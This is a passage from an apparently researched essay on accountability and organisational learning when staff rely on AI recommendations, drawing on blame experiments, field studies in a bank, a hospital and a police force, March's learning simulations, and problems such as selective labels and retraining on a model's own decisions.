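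Matschak and colleagues propose several safeguards that they did not test, such as reminding users that the final decision is theirs and requiring them to justify changing their own answer to match the AI's. The second safeguard would reverse the lender's rule, which makes officers justify only their overrides.

### Whom observers blame

An officer's willingness to override also depends on how others will react if the decision turns out badly. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, measured such reactions with real money. Sixty people first chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Before choosing, some read advice for one of the options, written by a person or by GPT-4, and others read none.

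A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. For each one, they could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and every point they spent took three from the person who had made the choice. This is how much they spent on average to punish the selfish choice:

| Advice | From a person | From an AI | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 | 4.34 |
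| None | | | 5.41 |
| To be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 | 6.12 |

Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it by about an eighth. Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no significant difference. The judges also rated how responsibility should be divided, on a scale from 0 (the decision-maker is fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is fully responsible). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average rating was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI, so on average the judges held the decision-maker mainly responsible in both cases. The difference was small, and the researchers treat the ratings as exploratory.

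People who rejected advice received more punishment, even when they did so to be generous. The judges spent about 2.2 points punishing people who gave to charity against selfish advice, compared with 1.9 for those who gave without advice. If a manager reacts the same way, a loan officer who overrides the system will face more blame for a default than one who approves a loan the system recommended.

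The comparison is limited because the participants judged selfishness rather than honest mistakes, and could punish only the decision-maker, not the adviser. The decision-makers also had all the relevant facts and were free to ignore the advice, so the experiment does not test the moral crumple zone, in which blame falls on someone who had little control.

Chan's participants could also punish other decision-makers, at almost no cost to themselves. According to Altiorem, they took an average of 13.3% of the earnings of decision-makers whose pay depended on repayment and who accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for those who chose not to find out whether race and gender affected the rating. Avoiding an explanation may ease someone's conscience, but it does little to protect them from punishment by people who know the explanation was available.

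### Calling the AI an employee

Some companies now give AI agents names and job titles and list them on the organisational chart. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* reports a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers described the AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors in its work. They also assigned a smaller share of accountability to individuals (down 9 percentage points) and a larger share to the AI (up 8).

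The full results are much more limited. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and analysed the experimental results of 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but the researchers told some managers that an AI tool had drafted them, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and others that a human employee called Alex had.

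Across all 813 managers, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The effects appeared only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their charts, who made up 23% of those surveyed.

| Managers at companies with AI agents on the chart | Told "AI tool" | Change when told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | −0.07 (16%) |
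| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points |

If this group made up the same share of the final sample, it had about 187 members, or roughly 60 for each label. The researchers also could not randomly assign managers to companies, and companies with AI agents on their charts were larger and more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or managers' own use of AI could explain the pattern, but none of them reproduced it. The result is plausible but needs repeating with a larger group of such managers.

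In an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explained the effect using the example of a spreadsheet. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve had made the mistake. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a company where this seems to have happened. When its AI agent, Kevin, gets something wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

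The extra requests for review are harder to interpret. In Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, the BCG partner Matthew Kropp calls this behaviour "passing the buck". But managers in the experiment were paid for requesting another review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised for it if they had caught most, so those who had reviewed the documents badly were right to ask for help.

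BCG has a commercial interest in how companies see these results. It advises businesses on AI, and three of the four people who wrote the paper work at its research institute. On the institute's website, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that the challenge is how to integrate AI agents, not whether to adopt them, and BCG sells help with that kind of integration. This interest does not invalidate a randomised experiment, but it is a reason to rely on the paper rather than the headline, which leaves out the null result for managers as a whole.

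### Careers, colleagues and real sanctions

In these experiments, a wrong decision cost participants at most a few dollars, and they would probably never meet anyone who judged them. A loan officer can lose a bonus, a promotion or a job, and answers to the same manager every day. These pressures could make officers more careful than people in a laboratory, but also more reluctant to disagree with a system their manager likes.

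Some evidence suggests that low stakes make laboratory participants look less attentive than people at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so incentives may not be the whole explanation.

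Real sanctions bring another problem, because employers have to choose what to measure. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a study of small-business lending, examined when loan officers improve on an AI's recommendations. Officers added more value when they used soft information, such as a judgement of the owner's character, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's or they had too much to process. Evaluating officers on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved made their soft information more valuable and reduced the harm from conflicts of interest, but it increased the harm from limited attention.

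## What staff do with recommendations at work

After a loan officer signs a refusal, someone has to tell the applicant and explain why. Most experiments stop before this point. Researchers who spent months or years inside a bank, a hospital and a police force followed what employees did next, and found that the reasons or predictions people receive sometimes differ from those the system produced.

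### Explaining a decision that the AI made

Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (July 2026) summarises a study of a German bank, a plant-breeding company and a consumer goods firm. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) gives the full results. In all three, an AI tool had taken over a decision that experts used to make. The experts could not easily overrule the tool but still had to explain its decisions. They therefore had less power than the officer in the loan example, who can override the score.

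| | Bank | Seed company | Consumer goods firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | Loan consultants | Seed sorters | Recruiters |
| To whom | Customers | Supply chain managers | Senior managers |
| Fieldwork | 2019 to 2025 | 2021 to 2023 | 2018 to 2022 |
| Days of observation | About 31 | About 170 | About 180 |
| Interviews and conversations | 70 | 23 | 46, or 56 by the paper's breakdown |
| First response | Hid the AI's output | Hid the AI's output | Displayed the AI's output |
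| Later response | No change | Added their own knowledge to it | Had it redesigned |

At the bank, consultants entered a customer's data and clicked "make a decision". If the tool refused the loan, it produced a page of bullet points that gave approximate reasons. The reasons often puzzled the consultants. One consultant described a customer with an above-average income and no debts whom the tool had refused because of an "unstable financial situation".

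Consultants kept this page to themselves, for instance by not turning the screen towards the customer. They gave reasons from their own experience instead, such as a poor credit history or an income threshold that had risen with inflation. One asked how the customer would know any better. The consultants were afraid that customers who saw how little a consultant now decided would apply online, and that the bank would then no longer need consultants.

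In one meeting, a consultant told a customer that the problem was his credit history. The customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, and the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he did not know about. If the consultant had made up this reason, it was worse than giving none. The customer might have spent weeks looking for a false entry at the credit bureau while the fact that counted against him stayed on file. Testing the software's explanations would not reveal this problem, because the explanation on the screen could be accurate even if the consultant told the customer something else.

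The law may also require a fuller explanation. When a decision is solely automated, the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A decision is probably still solely automated if the consultant can only enter data and read out the result, and a reason the consultant invents does not explain how the decision was made. Mayer and colleagues did not examine whether the bank met its legal duties in some other way.

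Customers seldom objected. "I guess you know best," one said, and some decided to try another bank. Most people apply for a loan only once or a few times over several years, so consultants rarely found out that their explanations had failed. The bank also missed out on complaints that might have helped it find errors in the tool. By 2025 one of its managers worried that customers would see no reason to visit a branch.

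### When the listener comes back with questions

Seed sorters used to judge seeds by sight and touch. Then a machine began scanning and sorting them at once, so no one could reverse its decisions. When supply chain managers asked why it had rejected so many seeds, the sorters would mention colour or size, even if the machine's model had used something else.

This did not satisfy the managers for long, because they needed to know what was wrong with a batch to decide which country to send it to. The managers, who worked with the same sorters all the time, complained. The sorters began to study the machine's images and noticed patterns they had never used before, such as uneven chlorophyll, which could mean that the seeds would germinate unevenly. They discussed these patterns with managers at weekly meetings, ran training sessions and set up small research projects to compare image features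 with how the seeds grew.

This is organisational learning in the full sense because the new knowledge became part of meetings and training, rather than depending on one sorter's memory. The sorters also got feedback on outcomes that a lender lacks. One sorter sometimes disagreed with the machine's choice and later heard from buyers that the seed was good.

But an explanation that satisfies a manager may not be fair to everyone else. Managers also used the sorters' explanations to answer buyers' complaints, and sometimes to blame the buyer and refuse a refund. Mayer and colleagues judged explanations by whether they persuaded the people who received them. They did not independently check whether the sorters had read the images correctly, which a buyer with a failed crop would want to know.

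Recruiters, by contrast, welcomed their tool because senior managers already doubted their judgement and it gave them something more objective to point to. It scored candidates' personalities and predicted their suitability from patterns in past employees' personality and performance data. Recruiters no longer saw CVs or motivation letters, and presented candidates with the scores and a word cloud of traits. Managers were impressed at first, but then asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad, and why.

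The recruiters spent four months working with the tool's developers on a new report. They wrote a description for each score, chose groups of high- and low-performing employees for comparison, and added suggested interview questions about a candidate's weak traits. Managers readily adopted the report. One told colleagues that a candidate's motivation was doubtful but she deserved a chance, partly because she had the highest AI score.

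The new report contained more human judgement than the old one, but it looked like the work of the tool alone. The recruiters saw this as a success, and one described their dream as letting "the tool speak for itself". A candidate who scores low on openness may be low only compared with the employees the recruiters picked. Nobody in the interview would know to ask about that choice, just as a refused borrower does not know to ask who set the cut-off. Mayer and colleagues suspect that hiding the recruiters' contribution will eventually weaken their position, but the fieldwork ended before they could find out.

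They attribute the differences between the three groups to two conditions. Experts hid the AI when clients respected their knowledge and displayed it when clients doubted their knowledge. Those who dealt with the same clients repeatedly then improved their explanations, while those who met each client once did not. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's finding that accountability works best with a well-informed audience that cares how people reached their judgement. The supply chain managers were much closer to such an audience than the bank's customers were.

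Three organisations are too few to establish these causes. The study also lacks one of the four combinations of the two conditions, since none of the organisations had clients who both doubted the experts and rarely met them. Clients' power could also explain the pattern. The recruiters' appraisals depended on managers approving their candidates, whereas a dissatisfied bank customer could do little except leave. The study cannot show how common invented reasons are in banking, but it shows that they can persist for years without anyone outside the meeting noticing, which a survey of consultants would probably have missed.

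### Radiologists who could not see why the AI disagreed

Doctors in an American teaching hospital had more freedom than the bank's consultants, because they could ignore the AI. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022), researchers spent more than 500 hours over ten months watching radiologists in three departments form over 1,000 diagnoses. In each department, the radiologists formed their own opinion before clicking to see the AI's result. The two differed in most of the observed cases, and none of the tools provided an explanation.

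| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Many CT images, viewable from several angles | Eight mammogram images | One x-ray of the hand |
| What the AI showed | A circle around a suspected nodule | Shapes marking suspected cancers | An age in years and months |
| Usual response to a disagreement | Investigated it | Dismissed it after a brief look | Looked again at the same x-ray, then usually kept their own answer |

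Only the lung specialists regularly used the AI's results in their final diagnoses. When the AI marked an area they had passed over, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, followed the tissue through neighbouring images and looked at earlier scans. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected marks and accepted the other two. Lebovitz and colleagues call this checking "interrogating" the AI, although the radiologists were examining the scan. They still did not know why the tool had marked an area, but they could find out whether the mark was justified.

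The bone age tool gave its users much less information. Radiologists compared the x-ray with a textbook that had one standard image for each year of age, so a result of 11 years and 8 months was more precise than they could check. One said she would have no answer if anyone asked how she knew. Technology already existed to highlight the parts of the x-ray that mattered most to the result, but the hospital had not installed it.

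These two departments fit the idea that people check an AI's answer when checking is easy. The breast department complicates this idea, because its tool also marked a precise place to look. A check has to be worth making as well as possible, and radiologists there had little time and little faith in the tool. They assessed more than 100 patients a day, averaging less than three minutes each, and years of marks on harmless tissue had convinced many of them that the tool was a waste of time.

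Lebovitz and colleagues could not establish whether the radiologists or the AI were right when they disagreed. In one case, a radiologist had called a patient back because of an area that the AI had not marked, and a colleague later judged it benign. This suggests that the AI may have been right, but only the patient's health over the following years could confirm it. The departments also differed in their tools, images and workloads, so the study cannot separate the effects of each.

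Radiologists remained responsible for the diagnosis when they used AI. As one lung specialist put it, "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". But they now also had to make sense of a second, unexplained opinion, even in simple cases, and this took extra time in all three departments. Their disagreements with the AI did not directly improve the tools, because American regulators do not allow an approved clinical system to keep learning in use. The supplier has to seek approval for a new version.

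### Police analysts who replaced the predictions

When the Dutch police introduced an algorithm that predicted crime incidents, intelligence officers took on the new role of answering for its predictions and explaining them to police managers. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) is a 31-month study of these officers.

These intelligence officers began as messengers who passed the predictions on. They then started to interpret them, for example by suggesting what might lie behind a predicted burglary. Eventually they acted as curators, deciding what was worth presenting and replacing the algorithm's predictions with their own judgement. They could not see how the algorithm worked any better than the managers could, but the managers had come to depend on them to explain it. The paper's title refers to the great influence the officers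 gained from a little knowledge.

Here the analysis itself changed, which goes further than the loss of caveats that Hill describes, in which a warning disappears as analysis passes from one person to the next. For example, an algorithm might predict burglaries in the north of a town, while an intelligence officer thinks the south more likely and the manager sends a patrol south. If the manager believes that the algorithm chose the south, a complaint about the patrol will lead to questions about the algorithm instead of the officer's judgement. The officer can defend that judgement but may never have to, because it looks like the algorithm's.

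The police would also struggle to learn whether the algorithm worked. If the patrol in the south caught a burglar, the managers might credit a prediction that the algorithm never made. A log of overrides would solve part of this problem by keeping the original prediction alongside the officer's change.

The officers' role changed gradually, so a single-session experiment could not have revealed the change. A study of one police force cannot establish how often this happens, but it does show why an organisation should examine what its interpreters do with predictions as well as how accurate the predictions are.

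### Findings that stay in one department

Some of the interpretation happens before a system reaches its users. Joshi and Chakraborty, in *AI in the Garbage Cans*, draw on 600 hours of observation and 67 interviews at three large banks, where data scientists and managers built models together. The managers thought it was rational to start with a business problem and then look for a solution. The data scientists started with patterns in the data and treated them as solutions to problems the bank might have. Each group was reasonable by its own standards, which may help explain why managers often turned down recommendations from data scientists they were keen to work with.

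Leaving the experts out does not solve this. In a 2021 study summarised by VU Amsterdam, van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman found that developers of hiring software alternated between excluding and including recruitment experts' knowledge.

Knowledge can also fail to reach other departments after the AI has proved useful. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) examines predictive maintenance, which uses machine data to anticipate faults before they cause a breakdown. At one pump maker, the service team's AI findings went into rule-based software but did not reach the design department.

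Suppose the AI finds that one type of bearing usually fails soon after a certain vibration begins. A programmer can turn this into a rule that the bearing must be replaced within a week of the vibration appearing. Technicians can read the rule, question it and keep following it after the company stops using the AI, so the company has learned something lasting. But it will keep replacing the same type of bearing for as long as it sells the pump. A designer who knew about the pattern might choose a better bearing and make the rule unnecessary. In Argyris and Schön's terms, the rule is single-loop learning and the better bearing would be double-loop learning.

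Herrmann's account of organisations suggests why findings like this can go unused. Departments compete and have different interests, and official procedures matter only as far as they become part of everyday practice. A service team may earn its reputation by fixing pumps quickly, while designers may have deadlines for the next model and no reason to reopen the last one. Herrmann therefore argues for keeping the organisation "in the loop" as well as the individual user. The weekly meetings at the seed company did this on a small scale by bringing together the people who understood the images and the people who had to act on them.

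### Whom executives would blame

Field studies describe a few workplaces in depth, so surveys are the natural way to find out what is typical, but they disagree about who is blamed when AI goes wrong. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026), an article in the trade publication Accounting Today, reports that studies found a wide range of answers, including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board.

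These answers may conflict less than they seem to, because "blame" can mean several things. After a series of wrongful refusals, a lender might seek compensation from the vendor, its board might have to answer to the regulator, and the chief technology officer might have to answer to the board. Survey respondents who can choose only one answer have to decide which of these the question means. Their answers also show what they expect, which may differ from what happens after a real failure. In the bank, the consultant was the first person to face an unhappy customer.

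In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 60% of executives said that they regularly use AI in their decisions. Deloitte advises companies on AI, so it benefits if AI use seems widespread. The figure also does not show how much AI influenced any decision, or whether the executives told anyone they had used it.

### Who answers for code that an AI wrote

AI companies face the same problem with their own software. Anthropic's model, Claude, now writes most of the company's code, while engineers direct and review the work.

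Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines of code a day now submits 3,000 lines a day written by an AI. At 300 lines an hour, reviewing each day's code would take 10 hours. The engineer cannot read everything, and has to rely partly on automated tests, on other AI systems or on reviewing only the most important changes.

Published rules on code review generally hold people responsible for the code they merge into the shared version of a program. Google's public code review guide, from 2019, gives reviewers ownership of and responsibility for the code they review. It tells them to look at every line assigned to them but lets them skim some material, including generated code. In 2019, "generated code" mostly meant repetitive files produced by simple, predictable tools. Now that AI systems also generate code, the exception, read literally, could cover most of a program.

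The developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, have a rule that AI tools may not sign off contributions. The person who submits the code must review it, sign it and take full responsibility for it. Wiles, whose experiment tested the effect of calling an AI an employee, takes a similar view of AI agents in general. In PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*, Wiles says that every agent has a human owner, who will be held responsible if it does something wrong.

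Such rules prevent people from blaming the AI, but they do not give reviewers more time. An engineer who signs off on 3,000 lines of code after reading 500 is in much the same position as the loan officer with two minutes per file. If the company set the pace, it shares responsibility for what the engineer missed.

Engineers have some advantages over loan officers. They can run code before anyone depends on it, they can often reverse a bad change within minutes, and a failure usually shows up whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. But tests written by either one catch only the faults they were designed to catch, and a security flaw can stay hidden for years.

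The written rules also don't determine what reviewers do in practice. All three radiology departments required staff to form an opinion and then consult the AI, but only the lung specialists regularly used its output. Similarly, a rule that makes reviewers accountable for merged code could lead one team to read the code carefully and another to approve it quickly.

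## Models of how organisations learn with AI

Simulations let researchers compare what happens when staff follow an AI system more or less closely, whereas years of observation inside a bank show only what happened there. A researcher writes rules for how people and machines form beliefs, runs the simulation many times, and changes one rule at a time. The results follow from these rules, so they are less useful when the rules are less realistic.

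### March's simulation

Much of this work starts from a model in March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). It has three parts:

- Reality is a list of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1, set at random.
- Each of 50 people has a belief about every fact: 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. These beliefs also start at random, so at first people know nothing on average.
- The organisation has a code, which stands for its rules, procedures and accepted wisdom. The code has an entry for every fact, and all the entries start at 0.

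For a lender, one of the facts might be whether seasonal workers repay well, and the code might be its lending manual.

In each round, people learn from the code. When an entry in the code differs from someone's belief, that person adopts it with probability *p₁*. The code also learns, but only from people whose beliefs match reality on more facts than the code does. If most of these people disagree with an entry, it may change to match their view. If *k* more of them disagree with the entry than agree with it, it stays the same with probability (1 − *p₂*)ᵏ, where *p₂* is a second learning rate. For example, if *p₂* is 0.5 and these people are split five to two against an entry, *k* is 3 and the entry has a 12.5% chance of staying the same.

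Nobody in the model checks a belief against reality. People copy beliefs from the code, and the beliefs of the best-informed people, including their mistakes, are copied into it. Eventually everyone agrees with the code about everything, and learning stops. March then measured how much of reality the code had right, averaging over 80 runs.

The code ended up with more knowledge when people adopted its entries slowly, and with the most when it also learned quickly from them. People gain at first from copying the code, because it is usually better informed than the average person. But the code can learn only from people who disagree with it, so if people conform quickly, it soon has no one left to learn from.

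Suppose the manual wrongly classes seasonal workers as bad risks, and 16 of the 50 officers know they are not. If *p₁* is 0.9, only one or two of them will still hold the correct belief after one round, and probably none after two. If *p₁* is 0.1, about nine will still hold it after five rounds, which leaves much more time for the manual to be corrected.

March also found that a mix of fast and slow learners did better than a group who all learned at the same average rate. Until beliefs settled, slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge but fast learners gained most from it, so nobody has a personal reason to be a slow learner. An officer who keeps questioning the manual will often be wrong, and when the officer is right, colleagues get most of the benefit.

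New recruits can also bring disagreement. They know less on average than the people they replace, but what they know overlaps less with the code. Moderate staff turnover improved the code when people conformed quickly and made it worse when they conformed slowly.

Turnover mattered most when reality changed. In one set of runs, every fact had a 2% chance of reversing each round. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then deteriorated until it was no better than guesswork, because everyone had come to share outdated beliefs. When each person had a 10% chance of leaving each round, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge.

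*Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (2024) later derived equations for a simpler version of March's model, and their results agreed well with simulations. This agreement supports the mathematics but doesn't show whether real organisations behave this way.

### When software takes the place of the manual

A risk score resembles the code in March's model because it gives everyone the same beliefs, although the model itself contains no AI. A new scoring model changes every score overnight, while a new manual may take months to change what officers do. If officers sign whatever the system recommends, *p₁* is close to 1. If the provider also never looks at their overrides, *p₂* is 0 and the system learns nothing from the officers who know better.

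Companies that use AI agents now write this kind of code down. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes packaging a software company's procedures as "skills" for its coding agents to follow. It accepts March's warning that an organisation can become increasingly efficient at a second-rate practice, which researchers call a competency trap. Its safeguards include letting an agent use general reasoning when no skill covers the task, and having staff write new skills from experience. The first safeguard helps only where no skill exists. If an existing skill is poor and every agent follows it, none will discover a better method, so improvement depends on staff noticing the problem.

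March did consider computers in a second model, about competition. When many organisations compete and only the best wins, an organisation's chance of winning depends less on its average performance and more on how much that performance varies. He expected that extra data and analysis would often improve the reliability of decisions faster than their average quality. An organisation using them would be less likely to come last, but might be less likely to come first. This probably matters little to a lender, which makes its money on thousands of ordinary loans, but it matters more to an investor in start-ups, who may depend on one or two exceptional choices.

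### Machines that learn alongside people

In 2021, Timo Sturm and colleagues published simulations in which both people and machine-learning systems contribute to an organisation's knowledge. The study later became one of four in Sturm's thesis, *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (2023). The study has three main findings.

First, machine learning can reduce an organisation's need for people to explore. One explanation is that a system trained on data can introduce beliefs that are missing from the code, as slow learners and recruits do in March's model. Even after every officer has accepted the manual's view of seasonal workers, the system might detect that they repay well, but only if the lender has made enough loans to them.

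Second, people's adjustments to these systems are largely beneficial, but under certain conditions they can help less or even do harm. This could happen if officers keep correcting a model until it agrees with the manual, because they would remove the disagreement that could have improved the manual. *Human-AI Interaction*, a thesis that seems to summarise the same simulations, describes continual adjustment as essential and does not mention the possible harm.

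Third, relying on knowledge from machines can help an organisation learn in a turbulent environment, but only if it invests heavily in setting the systems up and coordinates them carefully with people. A lender that buys a model and leaves it unchanged through a recession should not expect the same benefit.

Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Human-Artificial Intelligence Partnerships on Organizational Learning*, simulated AI assistants that each work with one person. The person and the assistant know about different things, so each can teach the other but can also disrupt what the other has learned. The organisation performed best when the two influenced each other equally.

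Equal influence is harder to arrange in an office than in a simulation. Hendriks, in *The Impact of Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration on Learning*, also reports a laboratory experiment in which teams of people worked with AI agents on a decision. The people consistently favoured their own expertise and often disregarded better solutions from the AI. Officers who sign every recommendation give the AI too much influence instead. If the simulation is right, the organisation learns less than it could in both cases, because one side has most of the influence.

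Organisations also change the world they are learning about, which organisation theorists call enactment. A lender that prefers salaried customers may close its branch in a fishing town, and after a few years its idea of a good borrower will come almost entirely from salaried people. Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues (2024), in *Organizational Learning and Enactment in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the best way to coordinate learning and enactment depends largely on how people learn, and on letting both people and AI act for the organisation. Hendriks's thesis adds that close coordination of these actions may be unnecessary if people and AI occasionally work together to keep their beliefs aligned. In March's model, though, learning stops once everyone agrees completely, so a lender should use this joint work to examine disagreements before removing them.

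### Whether AI narrows the search

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) are more pessimistic in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They argue that people develop varied routines because they have different experiences and think about what they are trying to achieve, whereas a machine-learning system applies formal statistics to data. Replacing people with such a system could therefore leave an organisation with less varied routines and less knowledge of why they work and when they apply. Balasubramanian et al. expect this to worsen learning myopia, the tendency to favour what already works over what might work better.

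Suppose the lender has ten officers who each see 40 applications from seasonal workers a year, and three of the ten usually approve them. The lender then gets up to 120 repayment records a year from a group that its manual warns against. If a single model replaces the officers and refuses all 400 applications, the lender gets none. The old arrangement was unfair, because the result depended on which officer opened the file, but the variety in the officers' decisions produced evidence that a consistent policy does not.

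This argument is theoretical and concerns replacement, so it applies less to a lender whose officers still form their own judgements. It does apply if the officers only sign off on the AI's decisions. Balasubramanian and colleagues also say that some conditions could weaken the effect and others strengthen it. In *AI and Machine Learning*, a later article for general readers, Balasubramanian concedes that generative AI, which the original paper did not consider, might absorb more of people's experience and knowledge. He still thinks people are better in many contexts at recognising mistakes and considering a wider range of options.

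Unlike Balasubramanian and colleagues, Sturm and Hendriks find that AI reduces myopia in their simulations. The two sides make different assumptions about what AI contributes. Balasubramanian and colleagues assume it replaces varied judgements with one statistical rule, whereas the assistants in Hendriks's simulations can bring knowledge from fields their human partners do not know. Both can be right about different systems. A model trained on one lender's past approvals will probably narrow that lender's search for customers, while one trained on the records of many lenders could reveal customers it has overlooked. But if every lender buys that same model, they may all overlook the same people.

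### Whether the person or the machine goes first

*When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) examines the order in which a person and an AI system work. It models a chain of yes-or-no decisions, each dependent on earlier ones. The simulated human gives more weight to recent decisions, and the simulated AI gives equal weight to every decision it remembers.

A simplified version shows the main mechanism, which is that the AI continues the pattern set by earlier decisions. In this version, 1 is a good decision and 0 is a bad one, and the AI makes a good decision whenever at least half of the earlier ones were good, and a bad one otherwise. If it takes over after 1, 1, 0, 1, the average is 0.75, so all its decisions are good. If it takes over after 0, 0, 1, 0, the average is 0.25, so all its decisions are bad. A system that chose at random would be right half the time in both cases, which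 is worse than the AI after a good start and better after a bad one.

In the full model, the best arrangement was for the AI to follow a person who had performed well. After a poor human start, random search did better than the AI. Sen and Jakkaraju use these results to question the common practice of having AI produce options and people choose among them.

They acknowledge that some of the results follow closely from the updating rule, and that real AI systems do not update by taking equal averages. Their model also concerns linked decisions, whereas loan applications are mostly separate cases. The model is more relevant to retraining, because a provider that trains each new version on the lender's past decisions builds on the previous version's record.

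### Outcomes the lender never sees

Most of these models leave out the fact that a lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the lender's decisions determine which cases get a label, or recorded outcome.

Suppose the AI predicts a 40% default rate for 400 applicants and recommends refusing them all, but their true rate is 20%. Officers override it for 20 of them, and four of those borrowers default. A rough 95% interval for the default rate is

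*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of loans. The formula is unreliable for small numbers, so the table also gives the result of an exact method.

| Loans made | Defaults | Rough interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 (20%) | 2% to 38% | 6% to 44% |
| 40 | 8 (20%) | 8% to 32% | 9% to 36% |

With 20 loans, the rough interval barely excludes the AI's prediction of 40%, and the exact interval includes it. The AI's estimate is twice the true rate, yet the lender could reasonably conclude that the evidence against it is weak. Forty loans would rule out 40% by either method, if the lender chose the borrowers at random.

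Officers approve the applicants who look most likely to repay, so a low default rate among overrides has at least two explanations. The AI may overestimate the risk of the whole group, or it may be right about the group and the officers chose well. For example, the 400 might consist of 100 people with a 20% risk and 300 with a risk of about 47%, which averages 40%. If the officers picked their 20 from the safer 100, the expected number of defaults would also be four.

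The lender would respond differently to each explanation. If the AI is wrong about everyone, the provider should correct the model. If the officers can identify the safer quarter, the lender should find out what they noticed and perhaps give them more freedom. Forty random approvals would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the approvals would produce about 8 defaults under the first and about 16 under the second. The lender would have to record which approvals were random and which were overrides.

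Courts face the same difficulty with bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial with an algorithm's predictions. The data show crimes only by defendants whom the judges released. The researchers relied on two facts: cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. Lenient judges released some defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed, so the data contain some of the missing outcomes.

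A lender could copy this by assigning files to officers at random and comparing lenient officers with strict ones. The method works only if officers differ in leniency, which they will not if they all follow the score. Even if they do differ, the lender would learn nothing about applicants whom every officer would refuse.

### Retraining on the system's own decisions

Missing outcomes become a more serious problem when the provider uses the lender's records to train the next model. Lenders sometimes estimate what would have happened to refused applicants, for example by using the existing model's predictions. In the example, four of the 20 approved applicants defaulted. If the provider assumes that 40% of the other 380 would have defaulted, it adds 152 assumed defaults, which brings the total to 156 out of 400, or 39%. The new model would learn a risk almost twice the true rate, and the provider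 might take its agreement with the old model as confirmation that both are right.

Training on the officers' decisions instead of on repayments would be no better. The officers refused 380 of the 400 applicants, mostly because the earlier model had recommended it, so a new model trained to imitate them would refuse 95% of similar applicants.

Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues analysed how repeatedly retraining a model works when this happens. Suppose a lender charges more interest to borrowers with a higher predicted default risk, which makes repayment harder. For one group of borrowers, suppose the actual default rate is 6% plus half of the predicted risk. If the model predicts 20%, then 16% default. The provider retrains it to predict 16%, and 14% default. The next version predicts 14%, and 13% default.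 With further retraining, both figures approach 12%, where the prediction matches the outcome.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the outcomes it produces no longer changes it. They proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. But a stable model need not be the best one. If the lender priced these borrowers' loans for a 4% risk, only 8% would default, and the lender might earn more or less. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find the 12% model accurate, but would not discover that the lender's prices had caused some of the defaults.

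An essay in Skeptic magazine calls the long-term danger a "decisional monoculture". It argues that as machines learn more and more from choices they recommended, they will amplify their own conservative solutions until the data contain too little variety for them to adapt. This is a fair description of the 39% example. The essay also states that data-driven machine learning does not experiment, but its designers choose whether it does.

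### Algorithms that explore on purpose

*Hiring as Exploration* (2020), by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, presents an algorithm that experiments when choosing which applicants a large American company should interview for professional jobs. An ordinary algorithm selects the applicants who most resemble past successes. This one also gives extra points to applicants who are hard to judge from the data, because the company learns more from interviewing them.

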